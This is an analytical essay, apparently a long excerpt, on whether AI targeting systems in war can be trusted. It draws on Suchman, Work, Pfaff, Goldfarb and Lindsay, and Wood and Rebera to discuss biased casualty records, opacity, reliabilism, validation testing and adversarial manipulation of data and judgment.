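Suchman's boldest claim is that we should question whether the members of a category such as "Islamic State militants" exist independently of the schemes that identify them. She is partly right, since people created the legal category of "combatant". But if classifying a man as a militant were enough to make him one, no such classification could be mistaken. Her own criticism depends on mistaken classifications, such as those behind a 2010 American attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed 23 unarmed civilians. It is safer to say that classifying a man as a militant can determine how an army treats him even if he is not one.

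Suchman's distinction does not defeat an argument made by Robert Work, who announced Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, because his argument is about choosing targets, not hitting them. Work said in 2021 that misidentification was the biggest cause of accidental attacks, that people make such mistakes all the time, and that AI might make fewer. He called this a hypothesis "to be proven" and said pursuing it was "a moral imperative".

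Suchman replies in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* that automated systems can't transcend the human knowledge practices that inform them. That is true of some errors but not others. If analysts independently mislabel 20% of examples, a program that follows the majority label among eleven very similar examples will be wrong only about 1% of the time, because the analysts' random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if all the analysts wrongly believe that men who gather at a certain mosque are fighters, the program will reproduce the error, and more examples will only make it do so more consistently.

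Which kind of error dominates is a factual question, and the answer may differ between targeting tanks and targeting people. Suchman's conclusion that automation "can only" make targeting worse is therefore too strong. Work's argument justifies testing the hypothesis, but not striking anyone before the results are known.

### Records that can't contradict the classifier

A test requires records of mistakes. An army that records everyone it kills as an enemy will have none, and even a partial bias can hide most of them. Let π be the true precision of the strikes, and u the share of wrongly killed people whom the army nevertheless records as enemies. The precision in the records is then

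π + (1 − π)u

If u is 90%, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 95% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 99% of the time. A commander comparing the two would see a difference of four percentage points instead of forty.

The damage grows if developers train the next version on these records. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes decisions about the future that rest on past data stripped of its context. In a hypothetical case, an army starts with 1,000 correctly identified militants. Its software adds 4,000 names, half of them wrong, and staff record them all as militants. Developers then train the next version on 5,000 names, 40% of them wrong, and nothing in the file shows which 2,000 are mistakes.

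Outsiders can sometimes find errors that are missing from a military's own records. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* describes how the journalist Azmat Khan and her team analysed more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian deaths between 2014 and 2018. Her reporting also drew on five years of investigations on the ground, where she documented death rates far above those the US military reported. But finding such errors can be slow, and a list of targets may change every day.

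Targeting can also reinforce an army's existing view of an enemy even when every record is accurate. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) draws on his active duty with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007–2008. He found that its targeting reinforced the "parochial worldview" of the naval special warfare community rather than clarifying the political reality of Anbar province. The unit concentrated on raids rather than on engagement with local people. Even if every man caught in such raids were a real insurgent, the unit could still misunderstand the province, because a database built to support raids mostly helps a unit choose whom to raid next.

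Collecting more data does not necessarily help. The flood of video and social media could overwhelm analysts, as Long admitted. Pfaff (2026) describes a stranger problem, called dilation, in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study that supports the military use of AI. Dilation occurs when relevant new information widens the range of probabilities instead of narrowing it.

For example, analysts may know that exactly half of the walled compounds in a district are military. An informant tells them that a particular compound is military. He might be honest, or he might work for the enemy and always report the opposite of the truth. Because the compound was as likely to be military as not before his report, the chance that it is military now equals the chance that he is honest. If the analysts can say only that this chance is between 20% and 90%, their estimate for the compound has gone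 from exactly 50% to that whole range. A database that stores his report as one more piece of evidence hides that they are less certain than before.

### Beliefs that nobody can explain

A more general objection applies even to a system with good data. An officer who orders a strike should be able to explain why he believes the target is military. If the belief comes from an opaque system, he can't explain it, so he can't defend the strike to a lawyer, a superior or the victims' families, and on this view he should not have ordered it.

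*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes between systems that are opaque in practice and in principle. A system is opaque in practice if the model is too large for anyone to examine in the time available, or if the user lacks the training. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including the developers, can connect the model's internal parts to anything meaningful. More time or training could help with opacity in practice, but a commander with ten minutes is in much the same position either way.

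Pfaff cites the philosopher Rico Hauswald's related distinction between an expert and an epistemic authority, who can also transfer expertise to others. A system might be excellent at recognising launchers but unable to help an officer see why an object is one. Huelss (2024), in *Transcending the fog of war*, argues that seeing is ceasing to be the ultimate basis of knowing in the US military. The officer may then have no view of his own to compare with the output.

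But commanders can't always explain their own judgment. Pfaff's example is General Ulysses Grant, who left his supply lines behind during the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. He rejected generally accepted principles and won, having seen possibilities that his subordinate William Sherman had not. If we allow intuition in generals, we can't object to a machine simply because nobody can explain it. Yet Pfaff concedes that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. We can't tell from a single victory whether he had insight or luck. We would need to know how he did over many similar decisions.

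### Trust without understanding

Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People justifiably trusted their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. On this view, an officer could be justified in believing an opaque classifier's output if the classifier is reliable in conditions like his.

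Pfaff cites Juan Durán for this approach to algorithms, called computational reliabilism, and Federica Russo and colleagues for four indicators that a computer system deserves trust. First, developers verify and validate the model. Second, they establish that it is robust, meaning it works in a variety of circumstances. Third, users build up a record of its successes and failures. Fourth, experts judge whether the assumptions behind all this are adequate.

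Pfaff accepts the reliabilist approach for software that classifies objects, since an operator can check the sensor data to see whether a supposed tank really is a tank. He considers it insufficient for complex environments, partly because past performance is a weak guide to new situations. He also objects that the approach treats reliability as a statistical property of the outputs rather than of the process. A reliabilist would answer that reliability is a property of the process, and that past outputs are only evidence of it.

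This answer shows why opacity still matters to a reliabilist. Imagine a detector trained on photographs in which every rocket launcher stands on concrete. It may have learned to recognise concrete, and it would still pass a test on similar photographs. If engineers could see what it had learned, they would know that the test result doesn't apply to launchers on grass. Otherwise they have to test it on grass to find out, which they may not think to do. Understanding a system therefore helps people judge where its good record stops applying, even though a justified belief doesn't require that understanding.

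### Whether a war can supply the record

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, an army would need to independently check about 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. Developers updated one Israeli target-finding system about 150 times in a single operation, so testing every version afresh would have taken about 45,000 checks. Most updates were probably too small to need a new test, but someone would have to determine which ones did.

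For physical objects, an army can build part of this record in exercises and add to it when it captures ground. Claims about who is a fighter are harder to check because the evidence must come from outside the surveillance that produced them. Captured membership lists might provide that evidence, though often long after the strikes.

Claims about an enemy's intentions may never have a track record that shows how reliable they are. Pfaff notes that the best available plan can still fail, and that the absence of an event doesn't refute a judgment that it was likely. Comparable crises are also too rare to test such claims over a long series of forecasts.

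*AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, another Suchman essay from Issues in Science and Technology, says that neither the US Defense Department nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess whether their targeting systems are valid. An army could have secret evidence that its software works well, and its own commanders might then be justified in trusting it. The public would still have no reason to trust it, because they can't know whether that evidence exists.

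The essay compares this with predictive policing, where an investigation by The Markup found that fewer than 1% of the predictions matched reported crimes. The investigation shows that outsiders can check a system's accuracy when they can compare its predictions with events. Its result is weak evidence about military software, which makes different kinds of claims from different data.

### Enemies who spoil the data and the aims

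*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives an economic account of why software that works in business may disappoint in war. According to Georgia Tech's summary, the paper divides a decision into data about a situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgment about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, just as cheap cars make roads more valuable. Both may be lacking in war, so greater reliance on AI makes people more important.

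Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that once an army depends on its data and judgment, both become attractive targets for the enemy. Decoys and camouflage spoil the data. Less obviously, an enemy could distort a commander's judgment by changing how bad each kind of mistake seems to him. As with a first strike, how bad each mistake seems determines how probable a threat must be before he attacks.

Suppose he starts with a threshold of 50%. After an ambush kills some of his soldiers, he may decide that letting a fighter go is nine times as bad as a wrong strike, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Even if the software's predictions are as good as before, he will now approve strikes on people who are probably civilians. An enemy who gains recruits from civilian deaths might stage the ambush to provoke such strikes. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, had already described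 human judgment as both an organisational strength and a "strategic liability".

Their account allows that prediction can be useful in war. An army that wants to intercept incoming missiles, for example, has a clear aim and can collect good data from tests, though an enemy may still add decoys. They also expected uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy rather than rapid robotic wars. The recent campaigns fit only part of that forecast. The software has been controversial everywhere, but in Gaza and Iran it also helped armed forces strike very fast. Weak data and unclear aims can make fast targeting dangerous without slowing it down.

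### Practical judgment with opaque systems

Wood and Rebera accept that many useful systems will remain opaque and ask how people could use them responsibly. By default, they would not deploy such a system unless it clearly improves results or reduces the effort needed. They also treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions can use up.

In their example, an enemy is mobilising but has not attacked. The commander can handle the present threats, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. If simpler systems and her colleagues can't relieve her, she could hand some tasks to an opaque system, such as analysing surveillance data or attacking only incoming missiles and drones. Otherwise, she may tire and make a series of small mistakes that add up to a disaster.

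They argue that an operator can learn an opaque system's limits by using it, much as a skilled handler knows an animal without understanding its brain. The comparison holds only if the operator gets feedback. A handler sees whether the dog has found the missing child, but an operator may never learn which of the system's names were right.

One of their arguments for human judgment is weaker. They say that people notice what matters in a situation in ways nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, someone would probably have built the ability into a machine. But the lack of written rules doesn't prove that software can't do a task. Machines have learned to recognise faces from examples, even though people can't write down all the rules by which they do it themselves.

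Their better argument is that recognising a lawful target doesn't settle whether to attack. They mention "naked soldier" cases, in which an enemy combatant is bathing or enjoying the sun. A system could identify him correctly every time, and a soldier might still have a good reason to hold fire. More accurate identification would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the soldier should do.

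Asking commanders to monitor their own judgment is also difficult in practice, because an exhausted commander may be too tired to notice the exhaustion. Wood and Rebera would have superiors withhold opaque systems from people who lack the self-knowledge to use them, but commanders who normally have that self-knowledge also get tired. It would be safer to set limits on the system beforehand, while the commander can still think clearly.

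Pfaff proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. It should represent the battlefield intelligibly, help staff form plausible explanations and improve through feedback. He also draws on a measure called cognitive resonance, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. By this measure alone, a program that told KGB headquarters what it expected to hear would have scored close to 1. Pfaff recognises that relying on experience can reinforce biases. His approach therefore depends on feedback, and the feedback armies most often lack is about enemy intentions.

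### Disagreements about facts and about words

The right data would settle some of these disputes. Work and Suchman disagree about whether AI reduces misidentification, and a fair comparison with independent ground truth could show who is right about a particular system. Experiments could also test whether operators learn to recognise the system's mistakes and how quickly an enemy can make its past performance irrelevant.

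Other disputes would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose two people know that a targeting program is perfectly consistent and wrong 30% of the time. One calls it objective, while the other calls this "pseudo-objectivity", Suchman's word for what datafication makes possible, because people chose the categories and many of the answers are false. They disagree only about what "objective" means, and could avoid the dispute by saying "consistent" or "true" instead.

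Calling intelligence "objective" can still mislead. An official who uses the word in court may have shown only that his staff followed a procedure, but the judges could take him to mean that the building was in fact a barracks. It would be more useful to give the error rate, the test conditions and how the testers determined the correct answers.

A third kind of disagreement is about whom an army may attack. Two people can agree about everything a Hamas police officer in Gaza did and still disagree about whether he was a lawful target. A program trained on a list that includes police officers applies one answer to that question, but its consistency is no reason to prefer that answer.
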